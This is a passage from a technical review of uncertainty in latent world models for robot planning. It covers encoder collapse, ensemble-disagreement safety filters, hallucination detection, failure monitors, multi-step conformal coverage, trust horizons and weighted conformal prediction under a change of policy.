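SIGReg rules out the constant encoder, but it does not determine what the latent vectors describe. Suppose the tablecloth differs between training episodes but stays the same within each one. An encoder could map each tablecloth to its own vector, spread these vectors like a Gaussian sample, and discard everything else in the image. Within an episode, the next encoding would always equal the current one, so both terms of the loss used by Maes and colleagues would be close to their minimum. A conformal set for this model would again be a single point with perfect coverage, but it would contain no information about the cup.

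Researchers have observed milder versions of this failure. *MotionJEPA* (2026) cites experiments in which feature predictors encoded fixed distractors specific to each recording and neglected faster movement in the foreground. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) treats the selective loss of information about dynamics as a separate problem from total collapse.

One remedy trains the model to identify the action from the latents before and after it. Neither a constant encoder nor the tablecloth encoder could identify the action better than chance. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) trains a model this way without SIGReg. The model never collapsed in the reported experiments, and it did better than SIGReg on two of four control tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. This training protects information about what the robot's actions do, but not about events that reveal nothing about the action, such as a person reaching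 into the scene.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that, with SIGReg, the learned latent space must be a rotation of the true one if the world's underlying variables are Gaussian and independent and successive observations are suitably correlated. Rotations preserve distance, so a ball in the latent space would be a ball in the true variables. These assumptions are strong, and discrete variables, such as whether a cup is on the table or on the floor, violate the Gaussian one. Even when the encoder keeps all the information, its coordinates can mix several physical factors, as *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out. The long axis of an error ellipsoid then has no simple physical meaning.

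SIGReg also acts on the encoder's outputs and not on the predictor. In *Flow-JEPA* (2026), noise added to irrelevant parts of the background cut LeWorldModel's average planning success from 86% to 67%, even though its latent space had not collapsed. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that predicted variance can collapse separately, shrinking towards zero when a probabilistic predictor is trained to match only the mean of the target encoding. With a KL score, a variance near zero would turn small errors into very large divergences. Training on random samples from the target distribution prevents this collapse.

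A frozen encoder, such as DINO-WM's, cannot collapse while the predictor trains, but its pretraining fixed what it retains about a particular cup before any robot data was collected. Freezing also does not make latent distance match physical distance. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) treats this match as a separate property and trains for it using recorded task states as labels, which most video lacks.

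Image reconstruction, which Seo and Bajcsy use, also excludes the constant encoder, because the decoder would have to draw the same picture every time. It protects a detail only in proportion to the pixels involved. Suppose the gripper slips in half of all attempts, and the slip is visible in a single frame as a change of a quarter of the brightness range in a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The patch has 75 colour values. A decoder that knows nothing of the slip can draw the midpoint, which is wrong by 0.125 per value. With a Gaussian pixel loss of unit variance, this costs

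$$\tfrac12 \times 75 \times 0.125^2 \approx 0.59 .$$

Encoding the slip would remove that loss but add $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the KL term, because the predictor cannot foresee the slip. The total loss is lower if the latent state leaves it out. A slip that stayed visible for many frames would be worth encoding, because it would add to the KL term only once but reduce the reconstruction loss in each of those frames. In Seo and Bajcsy's experiments on a real robot, the model takes features from a frozen image encoder as input and reconstructs both those features and the pixels. This gives more weight to whatever the encoder represents strongly, which may or may not include the slip.

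## Detecting imagined futures the model cannot predict reliably

A conformal threshold does not indicate how much error to expect when a planner considers an out-of-distribution action, meaning one unlike any in the recordings used for training and calibration. The calibrated regions in the previous section check whether a latent state resembles those from the recordings, but a world model can map an unfamiliar situation to a latent state that passes this check.

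*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of an unreliable imagined future, using a simulated car. The training data contained no drives into one rectangular area. When the world model imagined such a drive, the car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. The image after the jump looked normal, but the jump itself was impossible. Seo and colleagues therefore test the transition (the latent state together with the action) instead of the latent state alone.

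### Disagreement between predictors

Their method, UNISafe, estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of predictors. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier uses of this signal. Plan2Explore rewarded an agent for visiting states where the ensemble disagreed, MOPO subtracted a penalty from the predicted reward, and MOReL ended a rollout once it left the data. UNISafe treats high disagreement as a failure to avoid:

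1. Train a Dreamer-style world model on recorded trajectories and freeze it.
2. Encode the recordings to get triples $(z_t, a_t, z_{t+1})$.
3. Train $K$ small networks, each from different random weights, to predict $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and $a_t$. Each outputs a Gaussian distribution $f_k$. Seo and colleagues used ten networks for the car and five for robot arms.
4. For any transition, real or imagined, compute the disagreement $u$ among the $K$ Gaussians.
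5. If $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, count the transition as a failure, as if a failure classifier (a learned function that labels latent states safe or unsafe) had labelled the result unsafe.

The measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

$$u = H_2\Big(\frac1K \sum_k f_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_k H_2(f_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\ln \int p(z)^2\,dz .$$

$H_2$ is a form of entropy, so it grows as a distribution spreads out. The first term is the entropy of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every network predicts the same wide distribution, the terms cancel and $u = 0$, so randomness that the networks agree on does not count as disagreement. For Gaussians the integral has an exact formula, so the method needs no sampling.

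For two networks predicting one number, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the formula reduces to

$$u = -\ln \frac{1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}{2} .$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the score is 0.117. If both networks predict a wider spread, $\sigma = 3$, the same gap scores 0.014. The variance of the two means, a more common measure, is the same in both cases. The score can't exceed $\ln K$, about 2.3 for ten networks.

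Keeping the ensemble separate from the world model that generates the rollouts saves computation and avoids the instability Seo and colleagues expect from training several predictors while the latent space is still changing. But the small networks can make similar predictions for a transition that the world model predicts badly, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble may not reflect the model's true uncertainty. A single Gaussian also poorly describes the outcome of a push after which a cup either falls or stays.

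### What the threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues calibrate $\epsilon$ on held-out trajectories from the same distribution as the training data, so calibration involves no unfamiliar examples. Each whole trajectory counts as one case, and its nonconformity score is the level of disagreement that at most a share $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of its steps exceed. The usual conformal rule, with a tolerated miss rate of $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, turns these scores into the threshold $\hat\epsilon$. For a new trajectory from the same distribution,

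$$P\big(\text{at least } 1-\alpha_{\text{trans}} \text{ of its steps have } u \le \hat\epsilon\big) \ \ge\ 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}} .$$

For a robot arm playing the block-tower game Jenga, they used 30 calibration trajectories and set both rates to 10%, which makes the threshold the 28th smallest score. At least 90% of familiar trajectories should then have at least 90% of their steps accepted, so a random step from a random familiar trajectory passes with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$. The paper also states that a familiar transition passes with probability $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, here 90%, but calibrating on whole trajectories does not guarantee this.

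As with the calibrated regions in the previous section, the guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar cases go undetected. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which disagreement stays above zero away from the training data, but it can still be below the threshold.

Seo and colleagues argue that a transition above the threshold can be reliably classified as out-of-distribution, because familiar transitions rarely exceed it. The reliability of that classification also depends on how common unfamiliar transitions are. If they make up 1% of the total, and the test flags all of them along with 5% of the familiar ones, only about 17% of the flagged transitions are unfamiliar.

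False alarms matter more because UNISafe scores each state by the worst moment in its predicted future. A single flagged step makes the whole future count as unsafe unless a different action avoids that step. Yet the guarantee allows five flagged steps in a familiar trajectory of 50 when $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ is 10%. Setting $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ to zero would remove this allowance, but Seo and colleagues found that it raised the threshold so much that too many unfamiliar transitions went unflagged.

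How well the test catches unfamiliar danger therefore has to be determined by experiment. In one experiment with the car, the data were 1,000 trajectories that never entered the failure region. Seo and colleagues computed the unsafe states using the true dynamics, then compared them with the unsafe states computed in the latent space.

| Test for unfamiliarity | Unsafe states labelled unsafe | Safe states labelled safe |
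|---|---|---|
| Ensemble divergence, calibrated threshold | 95% | 93% |
| Ensemble divergence, threshold raised by 0.3 | 43% | 98% |
| Ensemble divergence, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 96% | 85% |
| Variance of the ensemble's means | 97% | 88% |
| Density of latent state and action | 87% | 98% |
| Density of latent state alone | 56% | 99% |

A density estimate for the latent state alone missed 44% of unsafe states. Adding the action to the same kind of estimate reduced this to 13%, which is good evidence for testing transitions rather than states alone. However, the result is sensitive to the threshold. Calibration produced a good threshold here, but it used no information about unsafe states.

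UNISafe is a latent safety filter, a controller that overrides proposed actions when the world model predicts they will lead to failure. If disagreement is also too high for the replacement action, the robot stops. In the Jenga setup, disagreement stayed below the threshold when the target block changed colour, but larger changes to the image raised it above the threshold and stopped the arm.

### Disagreement can fade while errors grow

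A filter that looks several steps ahead needs ensemble disagreement to stay informative during a rollout. Berger and colleagues tested whether it does on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained two versions of Dreamer's recurrent model, one with Gaussian codes and one with categorical codes, using five random seeds per task. Each model had an ensemble of five one-step predictors that, like UNISafe's, took the latent state and action as input.

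To measure physical error, they added a decoder that reads body positions from the latent state. They ran each rollout's actions in the simulator from the same starting position and averaged the absolute difference between predicted and actual positions. The extra decoder had almost no effect on how well the agents performed.

For each task and seed, Berger and colleagues took the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten rollouts of 50 steps from each. Physical error grew in rollouts from both kinds of start. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar ones it began high but quickly fell to the same level. When the model received a new image before each one-step prediction, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

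Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which rollouts drift towards parts of the latent space with plenty of training data. In a two-dimensional projection, a rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the paths that ordinary rollouts follow. An ensemble that predicted a simulated cheetah's physical state directly instead became unstable, with high disagreement among its members. Berger and colleagues describe these plots as observations rather than definitive findings, because the plots are qualitative and show selected rollouts.

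Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the rewards the simulator gave for the same actions, using 1,000 random starts per trained model. Rollouts systematically overestimated the reward, while one-step predictions from fresh images were accurate. A likely reason is that a trained agent's data mostly show it doing well, so a rollout that drifts towards familiar states also drifts towards success. An agent that learns from such rollouts may then favour actions that work only in the model.

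Disagreement is high at the unfamiliar starts because Berger and colleagues selected those states for it. That selection alone would cause some of the later fall, since the highest of many noisy values tend to be followed by lower ones. This effect does not explain the familiar starts, where disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew.

Low disagreement can even be justified at every step of an incorrect rollout, because the ensemble measures whether the next state is predictable from the current imagined state, not whether that imagined state is correct. Suppose a rollout places a cup two centimetres further from the table's edge than it really is. Every later prediction may be right for a cup in that position, even though the real cup falls.

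UNISafe's design avoids part of this problem. If the imagined car jumps to safety, the ensemble can flag the jump, and the safety value preserves that flag even if the later states look familiar. But Berger and colleagues also scored transitions, and the average disagreement from familiar starts showed no high period that the safety value could have preserved. These averages could hide brief spikes in single rollouts, so a test based on each rollout's highest disagreement might work better.

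In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) also found that ensemble disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data. Adding a fixed measure of how well the data supported each case made the ranking worse in both transfer tests.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, carry uncertainty forward through the rollout. In their method, LucidWM (unrelated to the LUCID set described earlier), the dynamics predictor outputs an amount of evidence for each class of a categorical code. With total evidence $S$ and a constant $W$, the doubt about a transition is

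$$u = \frac{W}{W+S} .$$

Training pulls the evidence towards zero except where recorded transitions support it. The standard Dreamer design mixes a fixed 1% of uniform probability into every prediction, which with $W = 2$ is equivalent to evidence of $S = 198$ for every transition, familiar or not. LucidWM calculates trust in an imagined future by multiplying together a factor of $(1-u)/0.99$ for each step, where $u$ is the doubt at that step. A transition with $S = 6$ has a doubt of 0.25, so it cuts trust in everything after it by about a quarter, and later steps cannot restore that trust.

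LucidWM raised an alarm before each of 20 falls in a control task, while the entropy of the predictions did not signal any of them. LucidWM would still miss a gradual drift through well-supported transitions. Doubt cannot fall below 0.01, and at that value the trust factor is exactly 1, so a rollout whose steps all have this minimum doubt keeps full trust however long it runs. Trust is also not a calibrated probability that the rollout is correct.

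### Where hallucinations arise

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from reality, and distinguish three kinds:

- **Perceptual:** the encoder and decoder redraw the scene wrongly before any prediction begins. An unfamiliar maze might come out with the agent in the right place but the walls of a maze from the training data.
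- **Ignored actions:** the dynamics predictor gives much the same future whatever the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions between examples and checking whether the prediction error rises by more than 10%.
- **Scene divergence:** impossible events appear over several steps, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. A rollout counts as divergent if it matches the real video no better than repeating the last frame would.

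Perceptual errors were a major problem in new environments. Reconstruction quality was about 21 decibels lower on ten unfamiliar tasks than on ten familiar ones, or roughly 120 times the squared error. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 trajectories of random actions per new task. Compared with repeating the last frame, rollouts were 11.3 decibels worse after retraining only the dynamics predictor and 2.7 decibels better after retraining the encoder and decoder as well. An ensemble of latent predictors can easily miss these perceptual errors, because the encoder may have misrepresented the scene's walls before the ensemble receives its input.

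Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra networks. The first is how much the predicted latent state changes when it is decoded and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction changes between the later denoising passes, and the third is the variance between predictions made from different random seeds. They divide each signal by the typical amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, all three had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality.

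Much of the signals' ability to detect hallucinations may come from motion itself. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinating case scores higher than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. For divergence, the signals had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, and motion alone had 0.93. This makes sense because repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves. For ignored actions, the signals did better, at 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion.

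Variance between seeds would also have given little warning about the CaliBench model whose die always landed on the same face, because every seed produced the same result.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination comes mainly from missing data. They tested only in simulation, so it is unclear how far this holds for larger models or real cameras.

### Finding the wrong patches

A score for the whole prediction does not show which part is wrong. *MEND* scores each of the 196 image patches in a frozen DINO-WM model. It adds noise to a real next latent state $z_{t+1}$ to get $\tilde z = z_{t+1} + \sigma\varepsilon$, then trains a network that takes $\tilde z$ and the current state $z_t$ and outputs $-\varepsilon/\sigma$, the direction back to the real state. When applied to a world model's prediction, the network outputs a vector for each patch. A long vector means the patch would have to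 change a lot to belong to a plausible next state.

In two simulated navigation tasks, MEND separated the half of predictions with larger errors from the rest with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69. A simple Gaussian model of valid states reached 0.65 and 0.63. MEND also located errors well, with an average precision of 0.71 and 0.87 across patches, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. It still identified the patches with errors 17 steps into a rollout, by which time the total error had more than doubled.

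The network does not use the action, and adding it did not improve results in these deterministic tasks. MEND therefore tests whether the predicted state could follow from the current one under any action. If the robot pushes a cup and the model predicts that the cup stays still, the prediction can pass, because the cup would have stayed still if the robot had done nothing. More generally, MEND works when errors lead to impossible states, but Berger and colleagues found that rollouts drifted towards familiar states.

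### Warning before an action and detection after it

After acting, a robot can compare its forecast with the next camera image. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested this on a two-armed robot that a technician controls remotely to plug in data-centre cables. Their world model takes features from a frozen Nvidia encoder as input and has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. They trained it only on successful runs, so that failures would look unfamiliar.

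The model predicts a mean and standard deviation for each number in the next observation's latent state, and these predictions can be used to compute two scores. Forecast spread is the average of the predicted standard deviations, so it is available before the next observation. Forecast error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and observed latent states. Ward and colleagues smooth either score over time and use its highest value in a run as the nonconformity score.

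| Score | When available | Successful runs passed | Failed runs flagged | All runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast spread | before the outcome | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Forecast error | after the outcome | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

These averages come from 32 random splits of a very small dataset. Ward and colleagues set thresholds using seven successful runs and tested them on seven other successful runs and nine failures. For their 85% target, the usual conformal rule uses the largest of the seven scores as the threshold and gives 87.5% coverage on average, close to the rates they observed. The pass rate for successful runs had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points across splits. With so few runs, the advantage of forecast spread over forecast error could easily be due to chance.

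In one failed run, the spread rose sharply while the grippers still held the cable, then returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view. A monitor that uses only the current spread would then have cancelled the alarm. The accuracy figures don't measure how early a warning comes, because an alarm at any point in a run counts.

Other recent monitors use one or both kinds of check. *ReAP* (2026) trains a detector to estimate risk from the current image and a separate predictor to estimate the risk of a proposed series of actions before the robot carries them out. Both learn from successful and failed runs without labels for when each failure began. The target risk rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed run, so an early frame gets a low value even if the mistake has already happened. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that compare predicted and observed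 transitions while the robot moves. *Foresight* (2026) looks for failure in the latent states that a world model predicts for the robot's actions. It calibrates its alarm on successful runs, and its limit on false alarms holds only if deployment resembles those runs.

A warning before an action can prevent damage, but it depends on the model's uncertainty being high when its prediction is wrong. Comparing the forecast with the outcome can also catch confident mistakes, and the new image stops the imagined state from drifting further. However, the comparison may come too late. A cup that falls from a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. At nine readings per second, a rate that all of Ward and colleagues' methods exceed, there is time for three or four readings. The comparison also misses a fall outside the camera's view.

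## Coverage over many steps and under a new policy

A robot that plans 20 steps ahead needs all 20 predictions to hold, but a one-step conformal set covers only the next one. If each step's set contains the true latent state with 95% probability and misses are independent, all 20 sets contain it with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 .$$

Real misses are rarely independent. They could all fall in the same 5% of trajectories, leaving the other 95% with none. They could also be spread so that every trajectory has exactly one, since 20 times 5% is 100%. Both patterns satisfy the one-step guarantee, so that guarantee alone does not ensure that any trajectory is covered at all 20 steps.

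### Splitting the error budget

The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at each step, however the steps depend on one another (the union bound). An engineer who tolerates a 5% chance of any miss over 20 steps can therefore allow a 0.25% chance per step. The conformal threshold is then the score with rank $\lceil 0.9975\,(n+1) \rceil$, which exists only if the number of calibration transitions $n$ is at least 399. With exactly 399, the threshold is the largest score.

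Nath and colleagues set the size of their error ellipsoids this way, dividing the tolerated miss rate by the number of steps in a plan, which is five for the simulated arm and ten for the cube and rope. They have plenty of calibration data, but they tolerate high miss rates of 10% for the arm and cube and 40% for the rope. If these rates apply to a whole plan, as in their theorem, the guaranteed coverage for the rope is only 60% over ten steps. If they apply to each step, the union bound guarantees nothing for the rope or the cube.

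The theorem also covers one plan rather than a whole episode. The robot carries out the first action of a plan, takes a new image and plans again. At a miss rate of 4% per step, a rope movement of average length in the training data (80 steps) could have about three misses.

Nath and colleagues assume exchangeability, which is unlikely to hold exactly if late steps are harder to predict than early ones, but a weaker condition is enough. If each calibration case is a transition from a random step of a separate trajectory, the uncertainty set misses the outcome at a random step of a new trajectory with probability at most 0.25%. The miss probabilities for the 20 steps then add up to at most 5%, however unevenly the errors are spread across the steps. This argument needs 399 separate trajectories. Many transitions from each of a few trajectories would not be enough, because transitions within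 a trajectory depend on one another.

### Scoring a trajectory by its worst step

Seo and Bajcsy treat each whole trajectory $\tau$ as one calibration case and use its largest one-step score:

$$S(\tau) = \max_t s_t .$$

The largest score is below the threshold exactly when all the scores are, so the usual conformal rule gives

$$P\big(s_t \le \hat q \ \text{for all } t\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The proof requires only that the trajectories are exchangeable, so the steps within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way. Nineteen calibration trajectories are enough to cover all steps at once with 95% probability. Seo and Bajcsy used 1,000 held-out trajectories for their simulated car and allowed a 1% miss rate, so their threshold is the 991st smallest worst-step score. The car's training runs lasted 100 steps, and splitting the 1% miss rate equally among those steps would take at least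 9,999 separate trajectories.

Worst-step scores also give smaller sets when large errors cluster. Suppose a robot drops its cup at the start of 4% of trajectories, and the model's error is then 10 at every step, while all other errors are below 1. With plenty of data, the worst-step threshold for 95% coverage is below 1, because the error stays below 1 throughout 96% of trajectories. Splitting the allowed 5% miscoverage evenly over 20 steps requires covering 99.75% of transitions, which raises the threshold to 10. If errors were independent across steps, the two methods would give almost the same threshold.

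The worst-step guarantee applies only to trajectories of the kind and length used in calibration. A longer run has more chances to exceed the threshold. The same threshold also applies at every step, so high scores late in the task enlarge the sets at the start. An engineer can reduce this enlargement by dividing each score by the typical score at that step, estimated from separate data.

### Feeding predictions back into the model

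Both methods cover one-step predictions that start from an encoded image. In a rollout, only the first latent state comes from an image, and the model's own errors enter every later prediction. Let $z_k$ be the encoding of the real observations at step $k$, $\hat z_k$ the rollout's prediction, and $f$ the learned predictor. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1}\| \le \|f(\hat z_k, a_k) - f(z_k, a_k)\| + \|f(z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1}\| .$$

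The last term is the one-step error, which a conformal threshold $q$ can bound. The term before it is the error already present, after the model has stretched or shrunk it. If $f$ multiplies distances by at most $L$, its Lipschitz constant, and every one-step error is at most $q$, then the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$q\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) .$$

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind for latent models. With $q = 0.1$ and 20 steps, the bound is 0.88 for $L = 0.9$, 2.0 for $L = 1$, 5.7 for $L = 1.1$ and about 665 for $L = 1.5$. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines this bound with conformal prediction. It limits the probability that any one-step score exceeds the threshold, then uses the Lipschitz constant to compute sets for later steps. The sets are valid but can quickly become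 too large to use, because the bound assumes maximum stretching at every step.

Training adds to the problem because it usually gives the predictor true histories, while planning gives it its own predictions. A model may therefore get little training on the slightly wrong latent states that occur in a rollout. *SkipWorld* (2026), a model for visual navigation, addresses this mismatch by feeding predictions back during training. Nath and colleagues do the same over five steps. When they trained on single steps instead, their planner's success rate on the simulated arm fell from 83.5% to 24.5%.

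Rollout training does not remove the drift, however. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, measured it on a chaotic equation with a known solution. They expressed the distance between each predicted latent state and the encoding of the true state at the same time as a fraction of the average distance between unrelated states. This fraction was 0.39 after 39 steps and close to 1 by the end of the 200-step window, although training had included rollouts of 128 steps. Chaos probably explains little of the early drift, since at the equation's average growth rate a small error would grow by only about 18% in 39 steps.

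Shah and Shrestha then added a loss that also trains the decoder on predicted latent states. With this loss, the decoded error took 7.0 time units to reach half the equation's normal variation, up from 3.9, but the latent distance after 39 steps was still 0.33. The test used one equation and a small model, with no camera images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, across the field, several remedies for compounding errors help but none eliminates them.

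Conformal prediction can also calibrate the drift directly. An engineer would start a rollout from the first image of each held-out trajectory, feed in the recorded actions, and score the trajectory by the rollout's largest distance from the real encodings. This requires exchangeable trajectories but no Lipschitz constant. The threshold would include all the drift that occurs with such actions, so the sets might be large.

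### Trust horizons

Instead of asking how large the sets must be after 20 steps, an engineer can fix a tolerable error and ask how many steps the model can predict within it. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, published in June, estimates this number from two measurements. One is the median one-step error $b$. The other is the rate $r$ at which small differences between latent states grow as the predictor runs. The estimated error after $H$ steps is

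$$\widehat{\text{Err}}(H) = b \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e^{rt} ,$$

and the trust horizon is the largest $H$ for which this stays within the tolerance. Wang's models typically had $b$ around 2.5 and $r$ around 0.2. With these values, the estimates for one to four steps are 2.5, 5.6, 9.3 and 13.8, so a tolerance of 10 gives a trust horizon of three steps.

The formula has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, but $b$ and $r$ are estimates rather than upper limits, so the horizon could be too long. Wang therefore multiplies the whole error curve by a factor $\gamma \ge 1$, calibrated on audits. Each audit compares the estimated horizon with one measured from real rollouts, and its score is the smallest factor that would have made the estimated horizon no longer than the measured one. For a new audit exchangeable with these, the certified horizon is too long with probability at most $\alpha$.

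In practice the correction factor was 1, because the uncorrected formula was already cautious enough in every audit. None of the 50 audits had a certified horizon that was too long, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 5.8% for the failure rate. The certified horizons were still long enough to be useful. The median was 67% of the measured horizon, and 27% of checks matched it exactly. But the horizons ranged only from one to eight steps, so these results give no evidence about a 50-step rollout. The guarantee also applies only to the horizon measured in a new audit, and does not bound the error of every individual rollout.

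Wang's main theoretical addition uses symmetry. If rotating a scene and the robot's action always rotates the real outcome, the latent state and the model's prediction in the same way, the rollout error is the same in every orientation. A certificate calibrated in one orientation then holds in all of them with no loss of confidence. On a table, gravity limits this to rotations about the vertical axis. In a test on 3D point clouds, three models built with this symmetry had no violations after calibration in a single range of orientations. One ordinary model had violations in 40% of checks, and in 11% after calibration in four ranges. Another ordinary model had none, but gave shorter horizons relative to what it could achieve. In a symmetric 2D task, ordinary models did as well as those built with the symmetry.

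With one trained encoder, planning worked best at about the certified trust horizon. Across ten encoders, Wang found no detectable link between the length of the trust horizon and planning performance, though the sample was too small to rule one out. More seriously, replacing the actions with zeros left the one-step error unchanged, so the predictor barely used them. Such a model can have a valid trust horizon and still be unable to help a planner choose between actions.

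### When a new policy chooses the actions

All of these guarantees assume that the robot will meet the same mix of situations and actions as in calibration. A planner tends to violate this assumption because it searches for actions with good predicted results. If it considers 1,000 action sequences and each has a 5% chance of a rollout error outside the calibrated set, about 50 will have such errors, and the sequence with the best predicted result may well be among them.

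A change of policy can reduce coverage even without such a search. Suppose 92% of the pushes in the data are slow, with errors of at most 1, and 8% are fast, with errors of exactly 3. With plenty of data, a 90% conformal threshold is at most 1. If half of a new policy's pushes are fast, coverage falls to 50% or less, even though the model and the physics are unchanged.

In October 2026, Mittal and Gupta applied a known correction, weighted conformal prediction, to this problem. It uses the ratio of the probability of each input under the new policy to its probability in the collected data. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the ratio is

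$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} .$$

Here $d$ describes how often the robot visits each state, and $\pi$ describes how often it chooses each action there. In the cup example, if the starting states are the same, the ratio is $50/8 = 6.25$ for a fast push and $50/92 \approx 0.54$ for a slow one.

Each calibration score is weighted in proportion to its ratio, and the new case is included as an infinite score weighted by its own ratio. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$ of the total. With 92 slow and 8 fast calibration pushes, each group has a total weight of 50, and a new fast push adds 6.25. The slow pushes make up 47% of the total weight, and all the calibration pushes make up 94%. The threshold for 90% coverage is therefore 3, which covers fast pushes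 too. For 95% coverage it would be infinite, because eight fast pushes are too few to bring the calibration weight up to 95% of the total.

The correction requires that the new policy do nothing that has zero probability in the collected data, since no weight can make up for missing cases. It also requires the distribution of outcomes for a given input to be the same under both policies. This second condition could fail if the latent state omits how heavy a cup is and the new policy tends to choose heavier cups.

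In most applications the engineer has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish inputs in the old data from inputs under the new policy, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier assigns probability $h$ to an input having come from the new policy, the estimated ratio is $h/(1-h)$. Training requires examples of the states the new policy will visit, but no recorded outcomes. To get these examples, the engineer must run the new policy or rely on a model's prediction of which states it will visit.

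Mittal and Gupta prove a limit on the damage from a wrong estimate. Let $Q$ be the true distribution under the new policy and $\hat Q$ the distribution that the estimated weights imply. Then

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha - \text{TV}(Q, \hat Q) ,$$

where TV is the total variation distance. The proof is short. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ under $\hat Q$, and switching from $\hat Q$ to $Q$ can change the probability of any event by at most the distance between them.

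### The test on robot data

Mittal and Gupta tested the correction on the DINO-WM model and the 192 robot transitions described earlier. They ranked the transitions by how far the robot's hand was meant to move and gave each a rank value $g$ between −1 and 1. They drew calibration transitions with probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda g}$, which favours small movements, and test transitions with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda g}$, which favours large ones. Movement size had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's error, so this shift made the test cases harder.

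For each value of $\lambda$, they drew 500 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The table shows average coverage for sets with a 90% target.

| Shift strength $\lambda$ | Distance between old and new distributions | Ordinary calibration | Estimated weights | Estimated weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
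| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, ordinary calibration covered only 55.0% of test cases. Reweighting restored coverage to 90.9% and raised the average threshold from 0.94 to 1.28. The theorem guarantees only 26.3% coverage for ordinary calibration under this shift, which is 90% minus the distance of 63.7%.

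Effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. It fell from 500 to 73 because a few large movements, with ratios of up to 20, had most of the weight. Capping the weights at 5 raised it to 125 but reduced coverage to 83.8%. The capped weights correspond to a policy that makes fewer large movements than the real target. Their distance from the target distribution was 18.7%, compared with 0.9% without the cap.

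Mittal and Gupta constructed the shift by resampling the same 192 transitions, without running a new policy on the robot. Resampling guaranteed that every test case could also appear in calibration. The true ratio depended only on movement size, which was the classifier's input, and the classifier had the right mathematical form to learn that ratio. A real planner could change many features of the latent state at once and choose actions that are absent from the data. The experiment shows how badly coverage can fall and that accurate weights restore it, but it does not test whether an engineer could estimate accurate weights for a real change of policy.

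The guarantee also covers only one step. To reweight whole trajectories, for example to correct a worst-step threshold, an engineer must multiply the action ratios of all the steps. If a trajectory had 20 recorded actions and the new policy were twice as likely as the old one to choose each of them, the trajectory's weight would be $2^{20}$, or about a million. A few trajectories could then outweigh all the others.

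### Updating the set while the robot moves

Reweighting cannot correct a change in the physics, such as a wet floor. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, a September paper, instead adjust the set during operation. At each step, the robot encodes the new image and measures the distance between this latent state and the one predicted for it:

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|_2 .$$

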